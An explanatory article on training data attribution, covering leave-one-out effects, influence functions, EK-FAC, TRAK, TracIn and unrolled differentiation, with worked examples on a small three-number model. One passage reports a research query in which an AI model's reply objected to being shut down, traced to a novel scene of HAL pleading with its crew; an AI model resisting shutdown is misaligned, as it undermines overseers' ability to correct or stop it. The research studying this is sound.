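# Valuing and Selecting Training Data by Its Influence on a Model

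## What does it mean for a training example to influence a model?

Training data attribution is the study of how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a machine-learning model. The behaviour might be a single answer, the probability a language model gives to one sentence, or accuracy on a whole test. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) breaks every such problem into three choices: which behaviour to explain, which units of data to credit for it (words, documents, whole sources), and how to measure the data's influence on it. Engineers use the resulting scores to find mislabelled examples, to trace a model's statement back to the training text that influenced it, and to decide what to train on. Some researchers also want to use them to set payments for the people who supply the data.

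Statisticians studied influence long before neural networks were in common use, because a single stray measurement can greatly change a fitted line and they wanted to know which one was responsible. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) gives an example in which the data lie along the line y = 2x except for one point at x = 5, y = 1.2. Including that point turns the fitted line by nearly a right angle, so it predicts all the data badly. The obvious test is to delete a point, refit the line and see what changes. Cook and Weisberg described this in 1982 as "case deletion diagnostics", and most modern methods are attempts to get the same answer without refitting.

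### Training a very small model

A training set is the collection of examples a model learns from. The model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. A loss is a number that measures how wrong the model is on one example. Training is a search for parameters that make the average loss over the training set small.

A very simple model has one parameter, θ, and always predicts θ. Suppose its training set is the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and the loss on a number x is the squared error (θ − x)². The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 3.

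A mean can be computed directly, but neural networks have no such formula, so they are trained in small steps. The same steps work here. The gradient of the loss describes how steeply, and in which direction, the loss changes as the parameters change; for this model it is 2(θ − 3). Each step multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameter. Starting at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, the gradient is −6, so θ moves to 0.6. The gradient is then −4.8, so θ moves to 1.08, and further steps bring it arbitrarily close to 3. Training a neural network updates all its parameters at once in this way, usually computing each gradient from a small batch of examples instead of the full set.

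A low training loss is weak evidence that a model will do well on new data, because a large model can memorise its training examples. Developers therefore hold some data back as a validation set and judge the model on that.

### Leaving one example out

The leave-one-out effect of an example is the change in a measured behaviour when someone removes that example and retrains the model. Removing the 6 from the small training set lowers the mean, and therefore the prediction, from 3 to 1.5, so the leave-one-out effect of the 6 on the prediction is −1.5. Removing the 1 instead raises the prediction to 4, and removing the 2 raises it to 3.5.

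Researchers more often measure the loss on some particular test case, or query. In the notation of Hammoudeh and Lowd, slightly simplified, the effect of training example $z_i$ on a query $z_{te}$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(z_{te};\theta_{-i}) - \mathcal{L}(z_{te};\theta),$$

where θ stands for the parameters after training on everything and $\theta_{-i}$ for the parameters after training without $z_i$. A positive result means that the loss rose when the example went away, so the example had been helping. The usual names for helpful and harmful examples are proponents and opponents. The sign is only a convention, and it varies: *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) subtracts in the other order, which makes a helpful example's score negative.

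Removing an example is also only one possible change. Counting the 6 twice instead of deleting it raises the prediction from 3 to 3.75, half as far as deletion lowers it. *Data Attribution at Scale*, a tutorial from the machine-learning conference ICML, treats predicting such effects as a "weighted refitting" problem. Deletion sets an example's weight to zero, and counting it twice sets the weight to two. Influence in the broad sense is the change in a measured behaviour that results from a stated change to an example's presence or weight, and a figure for influence means little unless both the behaviour and the change to the example are stated.

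Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, add a third thing to state: how the model responds to the change, for example by full retraining or by a single further training step. They tested how much these choices matter on a simple classifier for pictures of clothing. The classifier has a single best setting of its parameters, so they could compute reference answers accurately and keep approximation error out of the comparison. The ranking of training examples still changed when they measured the model's raw score for a category instead of its loss, and also when they gave examples extra weight instead of removing them. Two methods that rank examples differently may therefore both be correct, because they may be measuring different kinds of influence.

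### Attribution, valuation and selection

Writers often conflate three tasks that use these methods. Attribution explains one behaviour of the model. Valuation scores each example by its contribution to overall performance. Selection picks a subset of the data that has to work well as a whole.

The three-number model shows how they differ. Suppose the validation set contains two numbers, 2 and 5. When trained on all its data, the model predicts 3, so its squared error is 1 on the first number and 4 on the second, an average of 2.5. The table shows the result of each removal.

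| Example removed | New prediction | Change in loss on 2 | Change in loss on 5 | Change in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | +1.25 | −1.75 | −0.25 |
| 6 | 1.5 | −0.75 | +8.25 | +3.75 |

The two middle columns of changes are attributions, one for each query. They rank the training examples in exactly opposite orders. For example, the 6 is the only opponent for the query 2 and the only proponent for the query 5. The standard measure of agreement between two rankings is the Spearman rank correlation, which ignores the sizes of the underlying scores. It is 1 for identical orders, near 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones, so it is −1 between these two queries.

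The last column is a valuation. Work on valuation usually starts with a utility function, which gives every subset of the training data a score, usually the validation performance of a model trained on that subset. An example's marginal contribution to a subset is the rise in utility when it joins. If utility here is the negative of the average validation loss, the last column lists each example's marginal contribution to the other two. Such a data value is an attribution whose measured behaviour is validation performance. Deng and colleagues use "data valuation" and "data attribution" interchangeably when they discuss marginal contributions, but *f-INE* (2025) reserves "attribution" for leave-one-out effects and their relatives, and "valuation" for methods such as the Shapley value that account for an example's contribution to every possible subset.

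An example's value and its influence on a single prediction are not interchangeable, even though the same method computes both. The 1 has a value of zero because removing it shifts the loss on the two queries by 3 in opposite directions, and these shifts cancel in the average. The value column would therefore mislead someone who wants to know why the model did badly on the 5, because the 1 looks irrelevant there but harms that prediction more than any other example does.

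The best selection can differ even more from the one the values suggest. With room for two training examples, the best choice is to keep the 1 and the 6, which give a prediction of 3.5 and an average loss of 2.25. Choosing by value must give the same pair, because each value measures the effect of dropping one example from the three. With room for only one example, choosing by value fails. The 6 has by far the highest value, but a model trained on it alone has an average loss of 8.5. The best single choice is the 2, which has the lowest value of the three but gives a loss of 4.5. The 6 has a high value because it raises a prediction that would be too low with only the 1 and the 2, but on its own it makes the prediction too high.

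The effect of removing several examples can differ from the sum of their separate effects, even in a model this simple. Removing the 1 raises the prediction by 1 and removing the 2 raises it by 0.5, but removing both raises it by 3. Hammoudeh and Lowd report a similar pattern for related examples in general, whose effect as a group tends to exceed the sum of their separate effects. Anyone who builds a training set from individual scores assumes that such interactions are small. Deng and colleagues make this assumption explicit, noting that common selection rules, such as keeping the examples with the highest scores, judge each unit of data independently.

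Hammoudeh and Lowd contrast influence scores with coresets, which are small weighted subsets that can stand in for a full dataset. A coreset is a *sufficient* set of points, while influence methods mostly look for *necessary* points, whose removal would make the model worse even if all the other data stayed. Given several near-identical examples, many coreset methods select one and skip the rest as redundant, but most influence methods give them all similar scores.

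### What an exact answer costs

Measuring leave-one-out effects by retraining requires n + 1 models for a training set of n examples, one trained on the full data and one for each omission. Some models don't need retraining. If a model predicts the mean of its training data, removing x shifts the prediction by (mean − x)/(n − 1). The effects can also be calculated quickly and exactly for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by looking up the most similar training examples. Neural networks in general have no such shortcut, so each omission requires another training run. The runs can proceed in parallel, and storing the models makes it possible to measure new queries later without further training, but all n + 1 runs are still necessary.

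The number of training runs needed grows with the size of the training set. *LoRIF* (2026), which presents a faster attribution method, checks its method against true leave-one-out effects on GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The usual training set has 232,585 passages of text, so measuring the effect of every passage would take 232,586 runs, including one with nothing removed. The experiment cut the set to 1,024 passages and removed only 50 of them, one at a time. It repeated this 50 times to average out randomness in training, so even this reduced version took 2,550 runs.

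Removing examples in groups takes less compute than removing them one at a time, but it measures only the influence of each group as a whole. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, trained 270 models with different groups of data removed. Each model had 67 million parameters, and the researchers say their budget was too small for the same check at a larger scale.

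Retraining a model of the size people use is a major project, even once. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of openly released language models, says that its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation, on 1,024 high-end graphics processors. At two dollars per processor-hour, that comes to about $2.75 million. Retraining the model a thousand times, leaving out a different document each time, would cost about $2.75 billion, and a thousand documents are a negligible part of such a model's training data.

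Nearly all scores used for large models are therefore estimates, many computed from gradients without retraining. These estimates are also hard to check thoroughly. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) note in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* that researchers usually test an estimate by its correlation with true leave-one-out effects, but only on a small number of pairs of training and test examples, because the true effects take so much computation to obtain.

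### The same data, a different model

The discussion so far has assumed that a training set determines a single model. That is true of the mean, but a neural network also depends on random choices. It starts from random parameters and sees its examples in a shuffled order, and image models often train on randomly altered copies of their pictures as well. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices of a training run so that a second run can repeat them. Some variation can remain even with a fixed seed. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) points to low-level software for graphics processors that saves time by performing some operations in a non-repeatable way. In the library that the study tested, users could switch this behaviour off, but training then ran about 15% slower.

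Training with different random seeds gives measurably different models. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on thousands of repeated runs of an image classifier. The standard deviation of test accuracy across runs was 1.33 percentage points with one pass through the data and 0.45 with four. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), language models with 300 million parameters, trained on the same text, differed in loss with a standard deviation of about 0.008. Varying only the starting parameters, or only the order of the data, produced nearly as much spread as varying both, though each of these estimates rests on just five models. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found large differences between seeds in the benchmark scores of larger models, with 1.3 billion parameters, even when the order of the data was fixed.

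Models with similar average performance can also differ in which facts they recall correctly. In one experiment, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) chose a set of facts using one model, then trained a second model on the same data with a different seed. The second model answered only about 86% of those facts correctly.

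## How is influence estimated from a finished model?

An influence function estimates how removing a training example would change a model, without retraining it. It calculates how fast the finished model's parameters would start to change if that example were given slightly less weight than the others, then extrapolates at that rate to a weight of zero.

Hampel introduced influence functions in 1974 in robust statistics, the study of methods that a few bad measurements cannot ruin. Koh and Liang brought them into deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

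### Deriving the formula

Training on the examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$ gives parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta).$$

Now give one example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises $R(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta)$ instead. The minimum moves to new parameters $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the new parameters satisfy

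$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0.$$

This holds for every small ε, so the left-hand side must stay at zero as ε changes. Differentiating it with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

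H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p rows and p columns.

Extra weight on an example pushes the parameters in the direction that lowers its loss, and the inverse Hessian determines how far they move. They hardly move in directions where the average loss curves steeply, because even a small change would make the model much worse on the other examples. They move much farther in flat directions. Koh and Liang describe this effect as the "resistance" of the other training points.

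The last step is to find the effect on a measured behaviour f, such as the loss on a query. By the chain rule, f changes at the rate

$$\frac{df}{d\varepsilon} = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Each example starts with a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing it means setting ε to −1/n. The estimated effect of removal is therefore the expression above multiplied by −1/n, which cancels the minus sign.

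The sign convention varies, as it does for leave-one-out effects. Koh and Liang's score describes how adding weight to a training example changes a loss, so a helpful example has a negative score. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) omits the minus sign so that the score describes removal.

### The estimate for three numbers

The model from the previous section predicts the mean of its training set, 1, 2 and 6. The second derivative of its average loss, H, is 2 everywhere. At θ = 3, the gradient of the loss on the 6 is 2(3 − 6) = −6, so the parameter moves at a rate of −(−6)/2 = 3 per unit of extra weight on the 6. Removing the 6 changes its weight by −1/3, which gives an estimated shift of 3 × (−1/3) = −1, compared with a true shift of −1.5.

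For n examples, the formula estimates the shift from removing x as (mean − x)/n, while the true shift is (mean − x)/(n − 1). The true shift is therefore n/(n − 1) times the estimate, a factor of 1.5 for three examples, about 1.01 for a hundred and practically 1 for a million. The estimate is too small because the formula uses the curvature of the full dataset, but deleting an example also removes its share of the curvature.

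The table compares the estimates with the true values, using the same validation set as before, 2 and 5.

| Example removed | Estimated shift | True shift | Estimated change in average loss | True change in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.67 | +1 | −0.67 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.33 | +0.5 | −0.33 | −0.25 |
| 6 | −1 | −1.5 | +1 | +3.75 |

The estimated shifts are all too small by the same factor, so they rank the examples correctly. The estimated changes in loss rank them incorrectly, making the 1 look like the most harmful example when removing it leaves the validation loss unchanged. This happens because the formula approximates the curved validation loss with a straight line around θ = 3, and a shift of 1 is large enough for the difference to matter. This error also shrinks as n grows, because each removal then moves the parameter only slightly.

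### The first tests on neural networks

Computing and inverting the Hessian directly takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for n training examples and p parameters, which is too many for a model with millions of parameters. Koh and Liang avoided forming the matrix by using an iterative method that builds up $H^{-1}\nabla f$ from many Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. The result depends on the query but not on the training example, so it is computed once per query. Each training example then needs only its own gradient and a dot product.

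They first tested the method on logistic regression, a simple classifier with a single best setting of its parameters, trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. The predicted changes in loss closely matched those from actual retraining. They then tried a small neural network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished converging. To save time, they resumed training from the finished parameters after removing each image instead of starting again. For the 100 training images with the highest scores, predicted and actual changes had a Pearson correlation of 0.86. Pearson correlation measures how well two sets of numbers fit a straight line, so unlike Spearman correlation, it takes their sizes into account.

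Koh and Liang also used influence functions to debug a model that predicted which diabetic patients would return to hospital. They deliberately removed 20 of the 24 young children from the training data, leaving three who had returned and one who had not. The model then made wrong predictions for many children. For one of these errors, the four remaining children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. Inspecting the model's parameters had not revealed the problem.

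### What deep networks break

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neither assumption usually holds for neural networks. A network with more parameters than training examples typically has many equally good settings, with flat directions between them, and a Hessian with a completely flat direction has no inverse. Developers also tend to stop training early to save money or avoid overfitting. Away from a minimum, the loss may curve downwards in some directions, and the formula then moves the parameters the wrong way along them.

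The usual remedy is damping, which adds a positive number λ to the curvature in every direction, replacing H with H + λI. With a large enough λ, every direction curves upwards and the inverse exists. But damping also changes the estimate. In the three-number model, λ = 1 raises the curvature from 2 to 3 and shrinks the estimated effect of removing the 6 from −1 to −0.67. In a large model, damping hardly affects the contribution of sharply curved directions but greatly reduces that of flat ones, so the choice of λ can change which examples score highest. The derivation doesn't determine λ.

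Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested influence estimates on networks of increasing size. The first, trained to classify iris flowers, was small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. The Spearman correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also reduced it.

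On handwritten digits, the correlation was even lower in larger networks. For the test image with the highest loss, the correlation over the 40 top-scoring training images was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 in ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image model. The correlation also varied with the test image. In LeNet, a network with 44,000 parameters, it was 0.51 for the highest-loss image and 0.29 for an image with median loss. Weight decay did not always help. On a set of small colour photographs, the correlation in one 13-layer network was 0.73 without weight decay and 0.63 with it.

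On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15. This is weak evidence against influence functions, because the "true" effects were unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the same model for two more passes with nothing removed, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change that large can easily hide the effect of removing one photograph.

### A different question

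Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argued that influence functions in neural networks estimate something other than the effect of retraining, and do so fairly accurately. They divided the gap between the influence estimates and the results of retraining into five parts. Two are calculation errors, from the straight-line approximation and the inexact inversion of the Hessian. The other three arise because the formula describes a different experiment, which starts from the finished parameters instead of random ones, uses damping to stay close to them, and treats them as a minimum even if training stopped early. In their experiments, these three accounted for most of the gap.

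The three-number model shows the effect of stopping early. After two training steps its parameter is 1.08, well short of 3. If someone removes the 6 at that point and trains to convergence, the parameter rises to 1.5, the mean of the 1 and the 2. The extra training causes the rise, since removing the 6 can only lower the parameter. Training without the 6 for two steps from the original starting point would have given 0.54, so the true effect of the removal is −0.54. An influence function computed at 1.08 gives −1.64, which has the right sign but is about three times too large. Methods that follow the optimiser through training are designed to capture the −0.54.

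Bae and colleagues named the quantity that influence functions do approximate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Given the finished parameters $\theta^s$, it is the setting of θ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta,\theta^s) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

The term $D_i$, a Bregman divergence, measures how far the prediction on example i has moved from the finished model's prediction. For squared error, it is the squared difference between the two predictions. The first term therefore keeps the model's predictions close to their original values, and the last does the same for its parameters. With a negative ε, the middle term makes the model worse on the example whose influence is being estimated. The PBRF is therefore closer to making a finished model forget one example than to training a model that never saw it.

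To test this, Bae and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and removed random training examples one at a time. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the influence estimates and three possible reference values.

| Network | Retraining from the start | Retraining from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
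| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The estimates had almost no relation to the results of retraining from scratch. Earlier studies reported higher figures because they used easier tests. They resumed training from the finished model and checked mainly the top-scoring examples. Basu and colleagues had already found that agreement dropped sharply for lower-scoring examples.

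Bae and colleagues point out that many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't need exact predictions of retraining. That defence is less convincing for deciding what to pay contributors, where the natural question is how the model would have turned out without their data. Later researchers have still adopted the PBRF as a target. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), for example, judges estimates for groups of examples against the PBRF instead of retraining. Other work justifies influence functions by considering how removing data shifts the distribution of models that random training could produce.

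### Approximating the curvature with EK-FAC

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimated influence in language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The Hessian of a model that size has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so they used a much more compact approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

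The approximation first replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is computed as if the network's outputs were linear in its parameters near the finished model. This matrix never has negative curvature, so adding any positive damping makes it invertible. EK-FAC then ignores interactions between layers, which leaves a separate block of curvature for each layer.

The largest saving comes within a layer. The gradient of a layer's weights is a product of two vectors: the inputs to the layer and the error signal from its outputs. EK-FAC treats the two as statistically independent, so it can average them separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and its block of curvature has a trillion entries. Two matrices of a million entries each can approximate that block, and inverting them gives the inverse of the whole approximation. K-FAC does this too,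 but EK-FAC adds an eigenvalue correction, which keeps the main directions of curvature that K-FAC finds and measures the amount of curvature along each one directly from data.

The older iterative method often needs thousands of steps for every query, each requiring at least as much compute as a gradient. EK-FAC requires one compute-intensive fit per model, after which each query needs only matrix multiplications. For a square layer, it needs extra storage of about three times the size of the layer's weights. Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC only to the multilayer-perceptron layers, which hold most of a language model's parameters, and set λ to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer.

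Grosse and colleagues checked the estimates against the PBRF on small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC matched the accuracy of the iterative approach, was orders of magnitude faster across several queries, and beat a plain dot product of gradients, which ignores curvature. These checks show that EK-FAC computes the PBRF well, but Grosse and colleagues say they did not examine how well the PBRF itself captures what happens in training.

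Even with fast inversion, scoring every passage in the training data requires a gradient for each, which takes about as much computation as training the model. A naive method would repeat this for every query. Grosse and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One used a keyword search to pick 10,000 candidate passages per query. The other compressed the query gradients so that dozens of queries could share one pass over the data. They could still search only part of the training data, though in most experiments that part contained at least 10 million passages.

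One query was a reply in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential passages merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal seems lonely and pleads with its crew to stay. A keyword search can miss a connection like that, so the first shortcut biases the results.

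### Projecting the gradients

Another way to shrink the problem is to shorten the gradients themselves. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, began by approximating a trained network as linear in its parameters, with each example's gradient serving as its list of features. This turns a classifier into a form of logistic regression, for which statisticians already had a good leave-one-out formula. TRAK then multiplies every gradient by a random matrix, reducing it from millions of numbers to k numbers while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. The simplified score is

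$$\tau(z) = \phi(z)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^{\top}Q.$$

Here φ(z) is the shortened gradient of the query, and Φ holds the shortened gradients of all the training examples. Q weights each training example by one minus the model's probability for the correct answer. The matrix to invert is now only k × k.

The original formula for logistic regression also divides by one minus the example's leverage, meaning its share in determining its own prediction. This division corrects the earlier estimate for the three-number model, where each number has a leverage of 1/3, so dividing −1 by 2/3 gives the true −1.5. TRAK omits the division because Park and colleagues found that it made no difference to predictive accuracy, according to *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025).

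"TRAK: Attributing Model Behavior at Scale" judged its method, TRAK, by how well its scores predicted the outputs of models trained on random subsets of the data. On one image task and one language task, TRAK could match datamodels, which need thousands of retrained models, and ran 100 to 1,000 times faster. TRAK needs more than one finished model because it averages over a handful of them.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) benchmarked several methods in *dattri*. They found that influence functions did well on linear models, and that TRAK was generally best on neural networks at predicting the effect of removing many training examples at once. But they rated every method as similar to random guessing at predicting the effect of removing a single example from a neural network's training data.

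Projection also discards information. Under simplifying assumptions, the mathematical analysis in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) finds that shortening gradients from d numbers to k reduces an example's score for its own prediction to about k/d of its original size. Scores between unrelated examples, which are noise, may fall only to about the square root of k/d. If k is 1% of d, the meaningful scores fall to about 1% of their original size, while the noise may fall only to about 10%. If k is too small, the noise can hide the examples that matter.

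A large k takes a lot of memory, however. For a model with 8 billion parameters and k of about 4,000, an ordinary projection matrix takes up 128 terabytes. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024; presented at NeurIPS 2025) introduced a method called LoGra that reduces this to about one gigabyte. Like K-FAC, LoGra uses the fact that a layer's gradient comes from its inputs and its error signal. It shortens each of these separately and then combines them, so the full gradient never has to be held in memory. The shortened gradients can be kept on disk, so a later query is a search for similar vectors instead of another pass through the training data.

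Choe and colleagues tested LoGra on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a dataset of one billion tokens (words or pieces of words). LoGra processed data up to 6,500 times as fast as EK-FAC and used a fifth of the GPU memory. They measured accuracy only in small experiments, where LoGra was competitive with methods that need more computation. They also explain that projection doesn't have to ruin the scores, because damping already reduces the contribution of directions with little curvature, and a well-chosen projection removes those directions entirely.

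### Methods in use in 2026

EK-FAC was still a common choice in late 2026. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses it as a practical compromise between speed and accuracy, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses it too. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* also divides each score by the size of the training gradient so that sentences with unusually large gradients do not dominate the ranking.

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) instead scores a set of examples by how much more uncertain the model's prediction would become without that set. For a single example, this resembles a normalised influence score without the sign, so it does not separate helpful examples from harmful ones. The method's advantage is in choosing sets, because near-duplicates add little to a set's score.

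Sindlinger and colleagues made the most direct recent comparison of curvature approximations, training GPT-2-style language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For a given grammatical pattern or fact, they trained one model with the relevant sentences and one without, to confirm that the model had learned the pattern or fact from those sentences. They then checked whether the same sentences received high influence scores. They compared a method with no curvature correction, K-FAC, and TrackStar, which estimates curvature from the shortened gradients of both training examples and queries. They left out EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction because, in their experience, it did not clearly improve the results.

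On average, the top-scoring sentences were relevant to the query but did not always contain the pattern or fact itself. The method, the size of the model and the kind of knowledge affected how often they did.

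## How is influence traced through a training run?

An influence function uses only the final parameters. Trajectory methods also use the examples, learning rate and parameters from each training step. They can therefore handle a model whose training stopped early, and distinguish an example used at the start of training from one used near the end.

### One training step

Suppose one step of gradient descent uses a single training example z. With learning rate $\eta_t$, it moves the parameters from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_t - \eta_t\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$. If the step is small, the loss on a validation example z′ changes by roughly its own gradient times this movement, so it falls by

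$$L(z',\theta_t) - L(z',\theta_{t+1}) \approx \eta_t\,\nabla L(z',\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

The first-order effect of an example z on another example z′ is thus the learning rate times the dot product of their gradients. The product is positive when the gradients point in broadly the same direction, so a step that improves the model on z also improves it on z′, and negative when they oppose each other, so learning from z makes the model worse on z′. If the step uses a batch of b examples, it averages their gradients, so each example's effect is divided by b.

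*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) adds up this quantity over every step that used an example and names the total TracIn. In the three-number model from the previous sections, two steps with a learning rate of 0.1 move the parameter from 0 to 1.08, and the loss on the query 5 falls by 9.63. TracIn attributes a fall of 0.90 to the 1, 2.15 to the 2 and 7.17 to the 6. These add up to 10.22, slightly more than the actual fall, because TracIn uses a straight-line approximation of the loss at each step.

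Computing this for a real model would mean repeating the whole run for each new query. The practical version uses k saved copies of the parameters, or checkpoints:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_{t_i})\cdot\nabla L(z',\theta_{t_i}).$$

The method needs no Hessian, which makes it easy to program. On a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, the first-order estimates for single steps had a Pearson correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss. The choice of checkpoints mattered more than the error in these estimates. Checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling quickly gave better scores than the same number of evenly spaced ones, because gradients are small late in training.

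Garima and colleagues also gave wrong labels to 10% of a set of small photographs, then ranked all the photographs by each one's influence on its own loss. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained over 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions. To save computation, both methods used only the last layer of the network.

### What TracIn leaves out

TracIn divides the fall in loss over training among the training examples. It does not estimate what would have happened without an example, because each term covers only the change in loss at one step, and later steps may undo or enlarge that change.

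In the three-number model, the gradients of the three examples cancel once the parameter reaches 3, and the model stops changing. But each gradient is still nonzero, so TracIn keeps updating the scores. For the query 5, every further step adds 0.8 to the score of example 6 and subtracts 0.53 from the score of example 1 and 0.27 from the score of example 2, so the scores grow in magnitude without limit.

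Garima and colleagues defend the question TracIn addresses by pointing to near-identical examples. Deleting one of two copies may have no effect, even if the pair had a large one, whereas TracIn gives credit to both. This is reasonable for a method that divides credit among examples, but less useful for predicting what deleting an example would do. In-Run Data Shapley, a game-theoretic method for dividing credit, starts from the same one-step product as TracIn.

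### Carrying a change forward

Unrolling supplies the missing part by following a change through every later step. Imagine two runs that use the same batches, and whose parameters differ by a small amount $\delta_t$ before step t. Their gradients then differ by about $H_t\delta_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. After the step, the difference is

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx \delta_t - \eta_t H_t\delta_t = (I - \eta_t H_t)\,\delta_t.$$

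Each later step multiplies the difference by another factor of this kind. If the learning rate is small enough, differences shrink quickly in sharply curved directions, persist in flat ones, and grow in directions that curve downward. In the three-number model, the factor is 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, so each step shrinks any earlier change by a fifth.

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, used this idea to estimate what they call SGD-influence. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the basic training method that uses a random batch at each step. SGD-influence is the difference between the actual final parameters and those of a second run with the same starting point and the same batches, but with one example missing. If that example appears once, at step s in a batch of b, the estimate is

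$$\theta_T^{-z} - \theta_T \approx \frac{\eta_s}{b}\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,\nabla L(z,\theta_s).$$

An example used several times contributes one such term per use. The estimated effect on a query is the dot product of the sum of these terms with the gradient of the query's loss.

In the three-number model trained for two steps, removing the 6 from the first step lowers the parameter by 0.4, which the second step shrinks to 0.32. Removing it from the second step lowers the parameter by another 0.36, so the estimated total change is −0.68. The actual change is −0.71 if the run without the 6 still divides by the original batch size of three, as Hara and colleagues do. The previous section's figure of −0.54 came from averaging over the two remaining numbers, which gives each of them more weight. The influence function's estimate was −1.64.

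Unrolling and influence functions agree once training has settled. At θ = 3, leaving the 6 out of one step moves the parameter by −0.2, and each later step multiplies that change by 0.8. Over a long run, the effects of leaving it out of each step add up to −0.2 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = −1, which equals the influence function's estimate.

Hara and colleagues compute the scores backwards, starting with the query's gradient at the end of training and multiplying it by the factors in reverse order. At each step, the dot product of the resulting vector with the gradient of each example in that step gives the example's score, so one backward pass scores the whole training set for one query. Like Koh and Liang's method, the pass needs only Hessian-vector products.

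They tested the method on sets of 200 training examples, small enough to repeat the training without each example in turn. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which, like Spearman correlation, runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. For a linear classifier of handwritten digits, tau was 0.95, compared with 0.70 for influence functions. For a small neural network on the same task, it was 0.45, compared with 0.27. Following the run helped in both cases, but the estimates were still unreliable for the network, which had just two layers of eight units. Their bound on the error in such networks also grows very quickly with the number of steps.

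Storage is also an obstacle, because the backward pass needs the parameters from every step. For a model with 124 million parameters, at four bytes each, saving them over 100,000 steps would take about 50 terabytes. In larger experiments, Hara and colleagues also tried retracing only the last pass through the data, which worked about as well for finding harmful examples. But this shortcut cannot measure an example's effect earlier in training.

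### Dividing the run into segments

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that no one had applied exact unrolling to a model with more than 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, avoids storing every step by dividing the run into a few segments. Within each segment, it treats the learning rate, the average Hessian and the average gradient of each example as constant, and it estimates the Hessian and gradients from a handful of checkpoints.

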